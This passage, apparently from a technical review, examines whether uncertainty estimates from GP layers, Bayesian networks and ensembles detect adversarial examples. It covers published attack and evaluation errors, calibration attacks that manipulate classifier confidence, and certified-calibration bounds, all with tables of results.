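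| Model | Unrelated requests | Related requests |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.987 | 0.877 |
| GP layer | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.991 | 0.884 |
| Ensemble with GP layers | 0.999 | 0.916 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| MC dropout | 0.998 | 0.917 |

In large pretrained models, a single GP layer does at least as well as the ensemble while using a fraction of the computing resources. Combining the two works better than either alone, but MC dropout does just as well as the combination. BatchEnsemble also does well, although its members hardly disagreed in the small image networks of Zamyatin and colleagues.

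The GP layer was less successful at flagging toxic comments, where only about one training example in ten was toxic and the labels were noisy. MC dropout worked best for selecting which comments to pass to a human. Tran and colleagues suggest that uncertainty in the output layer is enough for simple data, but that difficult data also requires uncertainty in the features, which a single network with a GP head lacks.

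In all these tests, T5 chose from a fixed set of labels. A GP head has a further problem in a chatbot that writes free-form answers, because the variance of a token's score measures uncertainty about the next token rather than about whether the finished answer is true.

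## Does uncertainty rise on adversarial examples?

When Lu and colleagues attacked CLIP, its predictions became more confident on most datasets. CLIP's confidence comes from a single softmax, and many researchers have hoped that a better measure of uncertainty would rise under attack. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain why it might. Natural images lie on the data manifold, a small part of the space of possible pixel values. If adversarial examples lie off the manifold, where a network has to extrapolate, then a model whose uncertainty grows away from its training data should be uncertain about them, and a system could refuse to classify them.

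Adversarial examples are hard to detect from uncertainty because they are close to real images by construction. Attacks on CIFAR-10 commonly change each of the 3,072 pixel values by at most 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered image is at most $0.031\sqrt{3072} = 1.7$ from the original in Euclidean distance. Brightening the whole image by 3% of the pixel range moves it about as far. If uncertainty depended on pixel distance alone, any model that flagged the adversarial image would also flag the slightly brighter one.

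A Gaussian-process (GP) output layer computes its variance from the distance between an input's features and the training features. To change the label, an attack has to move the input's features across the decision boundary. The variance is high if they end up in the empty space between two classes, but low if they end up among the training features of the wrong class, in which case the GP does not flag the image as unusual. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes tends to end in the empty space, while one that keeps raising the loss moves toward the wrong class's training features.

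Models that average several predictions have a similar weakness. Smith and Gal prefer disagreement (the mutual information) to total entropy as a warning sign, because a digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high entropy without being adversarial. But disagreement is one part of total entropy, so it can't exceed the total. Suppose an attack raises the averaged probability of a wrong class to 0.99. With ten classes, the total entropy, and therefore the disagreement, is then at most 0.11 bits, compared with 0.92 bits for the two networks that confidently contradicted each other in the earlier example. An attack that makes the averaged prediction confidently wrong therefore also leaves little disagreement to detect.

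### Early positive results

The first experiments were nevertheless encouraging. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, attacked four kinds of Bayesian neural network on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They measured entropy, mutual information and the share of sampled predictions that differ from the most common label. As the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell quickly and all three measures rose. The measures also rose when the attack was computed on a separate, ordinary network.

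Random Gaussian noise had much the same effect on the uncertainties, which Rawat and colleagues took as a sign that the networks treat adversarial images as lying away from the data. The similarity could also mean that the networks responded to the visible grey speckle FGSM adds to the blank background of MNIST digits, and not to anything specific to the attack. At the usual MNIST limit of 0.3 per pixel, an attack can move an image a Euclidean distance of 8.4, nearly five times as far as on CIFAR-10. Rawat and colleagues went up to 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square.

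Bradshaw and colleagues tested their hybrid network, which replaces the usual output layer with one GP per class, against two attacks. Under FGSM on MNIST, the GP network's error rate rose much more slowly than the softmax network's. On adversarial images made for the softmax network, the entropy of the GP network's predictions approached that of a uniform guess as the changes to the images grew. The GP network also did better on CIFAR-10, but a tiny change was enough to fool either network.

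The second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\Bigl(z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq y} z_k(x+\delta)\Bigr),$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the true class and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. (The full method also stops rewarding the second term once the label has changed.) Bradshaw and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 images from each dataset. It always succeeded against the softmax networks, but against the GP network it failed 381 times on MNIST and 207 times on CIFAR-10. Where it succeeded on MNIST, it needed a larger change, by 0.53 on average with pixel values from −1 to 1.

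These results measure how hard the label is to change and give little information about uncertainty. On the successful MNIST attacks, the average log-likelihood was −0.72 for the softmax network and −0.83 for the GP network, or a typical probability of 0.49 and 0.44 for the true class. Both networks were uncertain between two labels because the attack stops near the decision boundary.

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, studied GP classifiers without a neural network underneath on four two-class tasks: malicious vs. harmless PDF files, spam vs. ordinary email, the digits 3 vs. 8, and the digits 1 vs. 9. The GP's uncertainty often changed under attack, so they tried a simple filter that rejected any input whose predicted mean or variance fell outside the range that covered 95% of ordinary test inputs. The table gives the percentage of inputs rejected when the attacks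 came from an ordinary neural network.

| Task | Ordinary inputs | FGSM, limit 0.1 | FGSM, limit 0.3 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1 | 5.9 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 83.2 | 0.2 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PDF malware | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The filter catches large, crude changes on two tasks and nothing on the other two. It rejects fewer of the Carlini–Wagner examples than of the ordinary inputs, although this attack did not take the filter into account. On the digits 3 and 8, the filter accepted all of the Carlini–Wagner examples, although the GP classified only 54% of them correctly, which is close to guessing. Grosse and colleagues noted that the attack and the RBF kernel both use Euclidean distance, and suggested that a different kernel might be less vulnerable to the attack.

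### Uninformative gradients

Another of Bradshaw and colleagues' MNIST results casts doubt on the GP network's apparent robustness. The GP network made more errors on FGSM images made for the softmax network than on those made for the GP network itself.

An attacker who knows the GP network's weights can do anything an outsider can. So if images made for a different network cause more errors, the direct attack must have missed some adversarial examples, and its low error rate reflects the attack's weakness. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. The gradient is zero or points in an unhelpful direction, even though a small change to the image would cause an error.

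Bradshaw and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the single large step that FGSM takes. With a linear classifier, a step in the direction that makes "cat" less likely leads straight towards the other class. With an RBF kernel, it may lead from the cat cluster into empty space, where the cat score is lower but still the highest, so the label stays the same.

The gradient can also be too small to use. For an RBF kernel, Grosse and colleagues give the derivative with respect to input value $i$ as

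$$\frac{\partial k(x_*,x)}{\partial x_{*,i}} = \frac{x_i - x_{*,i}}{\ell^2}\,k(x_*,x),$$

which is proportional to the kernel itself. At a distance of ten length scales from a training point, the kernel is $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$, and that point contributes practically nothing to the gradient.

The robustmax, which turns the GP's function values into class probabilities, also creates a plateau. The Carlini–Wagner attack needs logits, and the GP network has none, so Bradshaw and colleagues computed them from the probabilities. With the constant $\beta$ at 0.001 and ten classes, the difference between two of these logits can't exceed $\log(0.999/0.00011)$, or about 9.1. Wherever the network is nearly certain, the difference is close to this limit and almost constant. An attack that starts there has little gradient to follow, which could account for many of the 381 failures. Bradshaw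 and colleagues used the attack's default settings and warn that tuning might have made it more effective.

The evidence from CIFAR-10 is less clear. FGSM worked well against the GP network, and adversarial images made for one network hardly affected the other, so the sign seen on MNIST was missing. The Carlini–Wagner attack's 207 failures could be due to some real robustness, poor gradients or both.

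An attacker can avoid the plateau by targeting the GP's mean directly. With two classes, the variance pulls the probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so the mean alone determines the label. Grosse and colleagues used this fact to build attacks on GP classifiers.

### An attack that also keeps the uncertainty low

The follow-up study by Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, put the uncertainty into the attack. It looks for the smallest change that produces a confident error without raising the uncertainty:

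$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x).$$

Confidence here means the classifier's confidence in the wrong class. The attack targeted GP classifiers trained on 750 examples for each of five two-class tasks: spam, two pairs of digits, and two pairs of items from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the MNIST format. The attack always succeeded, though the confidence sometimes fell just short, at about 0.948.

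Keeping the uncertainty low required only slightly larger changes to the inputs. For the digits 3 and 8, the average change per feature was 0.029 without the low-uncertainty condition and 0.030 with it. For spam, it rose from 0.006 to 0.008. Such small increases would be expected if moving an input towards the training examples of the wrong class usually both raises the confidence in that class and lowers the variance.

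The altered inputs also fooled a Bayesian neural network that the attack had not used. On ordinary data, that network was uncertain mainly about its errors. On these examples the pattern reversed, and it was often confident and certain when wrong. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such measures "cannot be used as a defense". The tasks were tiny and the classifier worked on raw inputs, so the result does not necessarily apply to a GP layer on a deep network. But it came from the kind of model whose uncertainty could most plausibly be expected to rise on adversarial examples.

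### Errors in earlier studies

Smith and Gal went beyond MNIST and tested a 50-layer ResNet that classified photographs of cats and dogs. They reported that epistemic uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, could help detect adversarial images. In 2024, Feng and colleagues checked the published code of this study and three others that had claimed some form of robustness for Bayesian networks, and found errors in all four.

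The cats-and-dogs code left batch normalization in training mode, which rescales each image using statistics from its whole batch. Since clean, noisy and adversarial images came in separate batches, these statistics could reveal an image's type. The code also clipped the noisy images' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they ran from 0 to 255. This erased most of the images' content, made them nearly identical and gave them very low epistemic uncertainty, which made the detector's results look better. After Feng and colleagues corrected the code, detection was no better than random, and epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty.

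A third error occurred in all four studies. Attack software normally takes logits and applies the softmax itself, but a Bayesian network returns averaged probabilities, so the software applied a second softmax to them. With ten classes, a probability of 1 for the true class becomes 0.23 and a probability of 0 becomes at least 0.085, so the loss can only vary between about 1.46 and 2.46. Making an error more confident therefore barely raises the loss, and the attack's gradients shrink.

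Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) reported that Bayesian networks kept almost all of their accuracy on attacked MNIST digits. The table compares their figures with those Feng and colleagues measured after making corrections. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws sets of weights from very nearly the exact Bayesian distribution, and researchers treat it as the gold standard for small networks.

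| Method | Attack | Accuracy, reported | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Besides the double softmax, two problems had weakened these attacks. Some logits were so large that the softmax rounded to exactly 0 or 1, which made the gradient zero. The attacks also averaged the gradients of the individual networks, when they should have used the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. Rawat and colleagues had already derived the correct form for $M$ networks:

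$$\nabla_x L(\bar p, y) = \frac{\sum_m p_{m,y}\,\nabla_x L(p_m, y)}{\sum_m p_{m,y}}.$$

The correct formula weights each network's gradient in proportion to the probability that network still gives the true class. Suppose one network gives the true class 0.9 and another, already fooled, gives it 0.001. Their gradients with respect to the true-class logit have sizes of 0.1 and 0.999. In a plain average, the fooled network contributes ten times as much as the other, so the attack mostly targets a network it has already fooled. With the correct weights, the network that is not yet fooled contributes about ninety times as much as the fooled one. The same formula applies to a deep ensemble.

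Feng and colleagues accept the theory behind these two studies, which predicts that gradients vanish with unlimited data, but dispute the experiments. In the fourth study, by Zhang and colleagues (2021), the attack targeted one randomly drawn network instead of the average and took steps thousands of times larger than the allowed change to the input. Correcting the attack reduced accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2% at the limit where the study claimed the largest benefit.

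### Three tasks for Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests with four ways of approximating a Bayesian network: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, MC dropout, ordinary variational inference and function-space variational inference, a newer method with better uncertainty estimates. The attacker knew the whole model and could draw networks from it. The limits were the usual ones, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. (Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar.)

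The first task was to classify attacked images correctly. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a small convolutional network on MNIST and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 37.2 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 21.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| MC dropout | 10.2 | 0.5 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
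| Variational inference | 2.6 | 0.6 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| Function-space inference | 41.9 | 0.6 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

On CIFAR-10, function-space inference seems far more robust than the ordinary network under FGSM, but the difference disappears under PGD, which takes 40 smaller steps. Testing only with FGSM, as several early studies did, would have suggested a benefit.

In the second task, half of the images were clean and half adversarial, and the model rejected the most uncertain ones first. Feng and colleagues averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A detector that ranks the images at random scores 50% if every attack succeeds. The worst possible detector rejects all the clean images first. After it has rejected a share $r$ of all images, accuracy on the rest is $(0.5-r)/(1-r)$ up to $r = 0.5$ and zero after that, which averages to $0.5-0.5\ln 2$, or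 15.3%. By the same calculation, a perfect detector scores 84.7%. Feng and colleagues put the worst score at 12.5% because they treated the accuracy curve as a straight line.

Besides FGSM and PGD, the experiments included an attack called PGD+. It uses 40 steps to try to change the predicted label and another 40 to try to lower the uncertainty, keeping the altered image within the same distance of the original throughout.

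The third task was to reject images from unknown classes, which were clothing for the MNIST networks and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks. The attacker altered only these images, to lower the networks' uncertainty. The scores are again accuracy averaged over rejection rates.

| Dataset and method | Adversarial, FGSM | Adversarial, PGD | Adversarial, PGD+ | Unknown, no attack | Unknown, PGD |
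|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| MNIST, MC dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| MNIST, function-space inference | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, variational inference | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
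| CIFAR-10, function-space inference | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

Under FGSM, the scores are high, partly because the models still classify many of these images correctly and partly because their uncertainty rises. This agrees with the early positive results. Under PGD, every method on CIFAR-10 falls far below the random score, so the models were more certain about the adversarial images than about the clean ones. PGD caused this without targeting the uncertainty, because it kept raising the loss after the label had changed. The average NLL on the images that the CIFAR-10 models accepted was above 10 under PGD, compared with 2.30 for a uniform guess.

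After the attack, the scores for detecting unknown classes on CIFAR-10 fell to the minimum of about 15%. The models rejected nearly all the photographs from familiar classes before any of the house numbers.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST is a partial exception. Under the strongest attack, it scored 60% on adversarial images, which is better than random, but it scored only 41% on Fashion-MNIST. More exact Bayesian inference may therefore give somewhat better protection. The network had only about 100,000 weights, and the method takes too much computation for much larger ones, so it is hard to check whether the advantage would hold in networks of a useful size.

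### SNGP and deep ensembles

Feng and colleagues did not test SNGP, any other GP output layer or a deep ensemble. They do cite an attack by Zeng and colleagues (2022) that kept deep ensembles and uncertainty estimates based on RBF kernels and GPs from detecting unfamiliar inputs. This attack is more relevant to Feng and colleagues' third task than to altered images of known classes.

There are good reasons to expect the same failure, though. The limit on disagreement applies to ensembles just as it does to Bayesian networks. If a single small change can make all members favour the same wrong class, the ensemble will be confident and its members will agree. How often such a change exists has to be measured, and it depends on how different the members are.

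SNGP becomes less confident as its variance rises. An attacker can therefore raise the loss by raising the variance while the predicted label is correct, and by lowering it once the label is wrong, because lower variance makes the error more confident. Maximizing the loss thus pushes an ordinary PGD attack with enough steps toward wrong answers with low variance, even if the attacker doesn't explicitly target the variance. Spectral normalization limits how far the features can move in response to a small change in the input, but the bounds that work best in practice are too loose to rule out such an attack.

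### Kernel machines in 2026

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) gives some new support to the idea that kernels are inherently robust. The paper compares kernel classifiers with neural networks on eight datasets. The kernel classifiers work on raw inputs and score an image by its similarity to the training images, much like the RBF network that Hein and colleagues analysed.

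On simple grey-scale images, the kernel classifiers lost accuracy more slowly under attack than neural networks with ordinary training. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, kernel logistic regression was still 73.4% accurate when attacks changed each pixel by up to 40/255. LeNet was only 28.0% accurate, although its training had included adversarial examples. But on clean images, the kernel model was less accurate than almost all the others.

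The training loss mattered a great deal. Two other models with the same Gaussian kernel kept only 12.5% and 16.2% in that test, so the kernel alone cannot explain the result. On CIFAR-10, the gains over a fully connected network were at most about four percentage points on pairs of classes, and LeNet was more robust than the kernel models to changes with a per-pixel limit.

Yadav and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, with an attack that needs no gradients from the model. It picks a random direction $\Delta$, with each entry either 1 or −1, and compares the loss on both sides of the image:

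$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+\alpha\Delta,y) - L(x-\alpha\Delta,y)}{2\alpha}\,\Delta .$$

The average over many directions approximates the gradient, even where the exact gradient is misleading. As expected, this attack was weaker than exact-gradient attacks on most models, but it was much stronger against classifiers that approximate a Laplacian kernel with random features. Some of these classifiers had seemed to withstand very large changes, and Yadav and colleagues advise against taking those results at face value.

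SNGP approximates a Gaussian kernel with random features, and the study found no masking for that combination. Robustness was low with few features and rose steadily as the number of features increased. The study's tests on ten-class problems used 10,000 to 60,000 features, whereas SNGP uses 1,024. More importantly, SNGP applies the random features to the output of a deep network, which an attacker can manipulate. The study measures only accuracy and leaves the confidence of kernel machines on adversarial examples to future work, so it doesn't show whether their uncertainty rises.

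A formal guarantee would not depend on any particular attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) derives one for GP classifiers, against an attacker trying to turn a confident correct prediction into a confident error. Its settings can be adjusted to increase robustness, but this lowers accuracy and takes more computation. For a deep network with a GP output layer, a similar guarantee would also have to cover the hidden layers.

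### What a sound test requires

A claim that uncertainty reveals adversarial examples needs as much scrutiny as a claim of robust classification. Feng and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr (2022) that a sufficiently good detector can be converted into a robust classifier, though the conversion takes an impractical amount of computation. They add that, after about a decade of work, the only empirical defences that have held up at the usual perturbation limits rely on adversarial training.

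Most of the advice on testing concerns the attack, which should target the loss of the averaged prediction, apply the softmax once, freeze the normalization layers and keep random components such as dropout switched on. The tester should also monitor the gradients throughout, because a gradient of zero can be mistaken for robustness.

A simple way to check an attack is to raise the limit on how much each pixel can change until the model fails. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack has failed to find adversarial images that exist. The tester can then try adversarial images made for an ordinary softmax network, attack a version of the model without its random components, or use methods that need no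 gradients. For the GP networks of Bradshaw and colleagues, it would make sense to attack the means and variances instead of the flattened probabilities.

Finally, the attack must include whatever rule the system uses to reject inputs. If the system accepts an image when its uncertainty $u$ is at most $t$, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\bigl(\bar p(x+\delta),y\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad u(x+\delta)\le t .$$

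The developer can set $t$ so that the system accepts, for example, 95% of clean images, and then report the share of test images for which the attack finds an error that the system accepts. Unlike AUROC, this number does not improve when the model flags only easily detected adversarial examples and the attacker could have used ones that it accepts. The softmax baseline needs the same test, with its own confidence as the rejection rule. Otherwise, a GP layer or an ensemble could seem to help only because it faced a weaker attack.

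## What happens when the attack targets the confidence?

An attacker can do harm without changing any labels. If a system sends uncertain cases to people, the attacker can make the classifier uncertain about cases it gets right, or certain about cases it gets wrong. Let $u(x)$ be the classifier's uncertainty about an image $x$, such as the entropy of its prediction. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, write the attacker's problem as

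$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \gamma\, u(x+\delta), \qquad \gamma \in \{-1, 1\}.$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives an overconfidence attack, which lowers the uncertainty, and $\gamma = -1$ gives an underconfidence attack, which raises it. Many versions also require the predicted label to stay the same, so accuracy does not change.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, each with a confidence of 0.95, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. An underconfidence attack lowers every confidence to 0.55. ECE rises to 0.45, but accuracy is still 100%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack.

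### The effect on human review

Suppose a hospital's classifier labels 1,000 scans a day and gets 950 right. If its confidence in a label is below 0.9, the scan goes to a doctor. On a normal day the doctor gets 100 scans, including 40 of the 50 errors.

An underconfidence attack on every scan sends all 1,000 to the doctor, who may not be able to keep up. An overconfidence attack sends none, so 50 errors get through instead of 10. An attacker who knows which labels are wrong can combine the two, so that the doctor reviews the 950 correctly labeled scans while the hospital acts on the 50 wrong labels. The classifier's accuracy is 95% in all three cases.

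Some systems use the model's confidence directly. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that prices credit by the predicted risk of default. An attack on the confidence would make the lender charge the wrong prices even if every predicted label stayed the same. If the lender monitors calibration, an attacker could also trigger an alarm that makes the lender take the model offline.

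### Four calibration attacks

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested four attacks that change a network's confidence without changing its predicted label. The underconfidence attack brings the two most likely classes close to a tie, and the overconfidence attack pushes the confidence towards 1. The maximum miscalibration attack makes correct predictions underconfident and wrong ones overconfident. The random confidence attack picks a random target confidence for each image, which makes the results look less suspicious.

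The models were a 50-layer ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT), fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, on Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and on a set of German traffic signs. The attacker could see the models' outputs but not their weights. The table shows ECE.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | No attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
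| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

The overconfidence attack lowered ECE in four of the six cases. These models were already underconfident and rarely wrong, so higher confidence was appropriate for most of their predictions. The attack can still be harmful because it also raises the confidence of the errors that a person should review. This has little effect on ECE when errors are rare.

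In theory, the maximum miscalibration attack could raise ECE to $1 - a/K$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $K$ the number of classes. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100 that is 0.99, far above the measured 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited number of attack steps, but the attack's objective also contributes, because confidence can still be as high as 0.5 when two classes are tied. If every correct prediction had a confidence of 0.5 and every error a confidence of 1, ECE would be 0.56.

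Lowering the confidence was easier than raising it. For ViT predictions on CIFAR-100 with a confidence near 0.9, the attack needed 20 queries on average to lower the confidence by ten points, but 884 when trying to raise it by as much. This is partly because raising a high confidence takes a larger change in the logits than lowering it. With two classes, going from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the difference between the logits by 0.8, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it by 2.4.

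The attacks are not all as hard to detect as Obadinma and colleagues say. On CIFAR-100, three detectors recognised the ordinary label attack with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 and the underconfidence attack with 0.54 to 0.90. But when the attacker used the model's gradients to raise the confidence, all three scored at least 0.89. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detectors.

### Which defences helped?

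The next table shows some of the defences against the maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100. Each ECE cell gives the value before the attack, then the value after it.

| Defence | ResNet accuracy | ResNet ECE | ViT accuracy | ViT ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 / 0.606 | 93.5% | 0.064 / 0.616 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 / 0.643 | 93.8% | 0.014 / 0.568 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 / 0.431 | 88.6% | 0.066 / 0.519 |
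| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 / 0.504 | 92.2% | 0.026 / 0.537 |
| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 88.0% | 0.038 / 0.225 | 93.8% | 0.106 / 0.200 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 / 0.218 | 93.8% | 0.044 / 0.137 |

Temperature scaling gives almost no protection because it applies the same correction to every image. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, helps somewhat but lowers accuracy. Obadinma and colleagues designed a defence for this purpose that trains the network on calibration attacks, but it worked less well than ordinary adversarial training.

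Adversarial Attack Against Attackers adjusts the model's outputs to mislead an attacker who searches by querying the model. The attacker in this table is of that kind, so the good result may not hold against one who knows the defence and works around it.

Compression scaling, also by Obadinma and colleagues, moves low confidences into a narrower, higher range. It has the lowest ECE after the attack for both models, but this is less impressive than it looks. Since these attacks never change a label, a model that reported its overall accuracy as the confidence for every image would have an ECE of zero before and after any of them. Compression scaling moves closer to this by making the confidences more alike. If it keeps them in their original order, as its design suggests, errors still have the highest confidences after the attack, so a hospital that reviews its least certain scans would still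 review the wrong ones.

Obadinma and colleagues also averaged the ResNet and the ViT to see if an ensemble would resist an attack designed for the ViT alone. The gradient-based attack reduced the ensemble's mean confidence from 0.92 to 0.64, and they conclude that ensembling does not fully protect a model. But ECE was only 0.048 after the attack. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, so the ensemble's accuracy must have fallen to between 59% and 69%. The attack kept only the ViT's labels fixed, so it was in effect a successful label attack on the ensemble, whose confidence fell by roughly as much as its accuracy.

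### Attacks on ensembles, MC dropout and DUQ

In a 2023 study, Ledda and colleagues ran overconfidence attacks on CIFAR-10 against deep ensembles of five networks, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout and deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which measures the distance to the nearest class centre in feature space. Pushing the averaged prediction towards the class it already favoured worked better than minimizing the variance of the predictions.

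Deep ensembles were the least robust in these experiments. Pixel changes of up to 8/255 reduced the variance between the ensemble's predictions to around $10^{-6}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout, although both started at similar levels. One possible reason is that an ensemble consists of five fixed networks, which the attacker can target exactly, while dropout draws new random networks at every pass. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a variance of $10^{-4}$ is a standard deviation of 0.01, so neither method would warn a user.

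The attacks also reversed the order in which the methods rejected images. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images and attacked the unfamiliar ones. Without an attack, each method tended to reject the unfamiliar images first. As the attack was allowed to change the images more, the methods started to reject the familiar ones first.

Even small changes to an image spoiled DUQ's ranking. An attacker only has to move the image's features towards the nearest class centre, which both makes the prediction more certain and reduces the measured distance. The same strategy should work against SNGP, which the study did not include.

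In semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, an attack that minimized the variance left object outlines uncertain. An attack that pushed all pixels towards the most common class, usually the background, removed that uncertainty too. On a medical scan, such an attack could produce a confident map that shows no tumour.

### Does adversarial training protect the confidence?

A two-class prediction is most uncertain at the decision boundary. Adversarial training makes it harder to push an image to the boundary, so it should also limit underconfidence attacks. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) argues that adversarial training limits overconfidence attacks as well, because it makes networks underconfident.

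Suppose an image belongs to class A with probability $z$ and to class B otherwise. The network gives class A a probability of $\alpha$, and an attacker can always lower the probability of the true class by $\beta$. The expected loss under attack is

$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best prediction:

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1).$$

For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network should report 0.74 on the clean image, 16 percentage points below the true probability. The result covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches this optimum.

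Ledda and colleagues then attacked 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. They allowed changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table averages their figures for signed ECE, where a positive value means underconfidence.

| Networks | No attack | Underconfidence attack | Overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 on CIFAR-10 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
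| 8 on ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.23 | −0.08 |

The attacks move the CIFAR-10 networks by only about 0.1 in either direction. But these networks are underconfident by 0.19 without an attack, so the overconfidence attack improves their calibration on average.

Emde and colleagues found a similar drawback to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their ordinary network had an ECE of 0.03 without an attack and 0.19 under the worst of four confidence attacks. The adversarially trained network had an ECE of 0.21 without an attack and 0.26 under the worst one, so it was worse calibrated on clean images than the ordinary network was under attack. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 2/255, adversarial training was clearly worthwhile. Under attack, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.47 for the ordinary network, but only from 0.09 to 0.14 for the adversarially trained one.

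Ledda and colleagues rank the 23 networks by how far an attacker can move the entropy. Networks that are uncertain about everything do well on this measure, and a network that always predicted the uniform distribution would rank first. The CIFAR-10 network in second place is a small ResNet that keeps only 52% accuracy under label attacks but has high entropy on most images. The first-place network has a known gradient-masking problem, and Ledda and colleagues mark its result as unreliable.

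Adversarial training did not make the networks good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. An overconfidence attack reduced the AUROC against ten unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes from 0.84 to 0.67 for one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, and from 0.84 to 0.35 for another. Even without an attack, the first network had an AUROC of only 0.65 on handwritten digits.

### Certified calibration

A network that withstands these attacks might still fail against a better one. Emde and colleagues therefore look for a limit on how bad calibration can get under any attack of a given size. They start from randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the predictions. The average changes slowly as the image changes, so they can calculate a radius around each image within which the label stays the same and the confidence stays between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit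 $u_i$. These guarantees hold only with high probability because they rely on random samples (100,000 per image in their main evaluation).

They use the yes-or-no version of the Brier score, which considers only whether the predicted label is correct. Since the attacker cannot change the label within the radius, the worst they can do is lower the confidence of correct predictions to $l_i$ and raise that of errors to $u_i$:

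$$\mathrm{Brier} \le \frac1N\Bigl(\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_i)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_i^2\Bigr).$$

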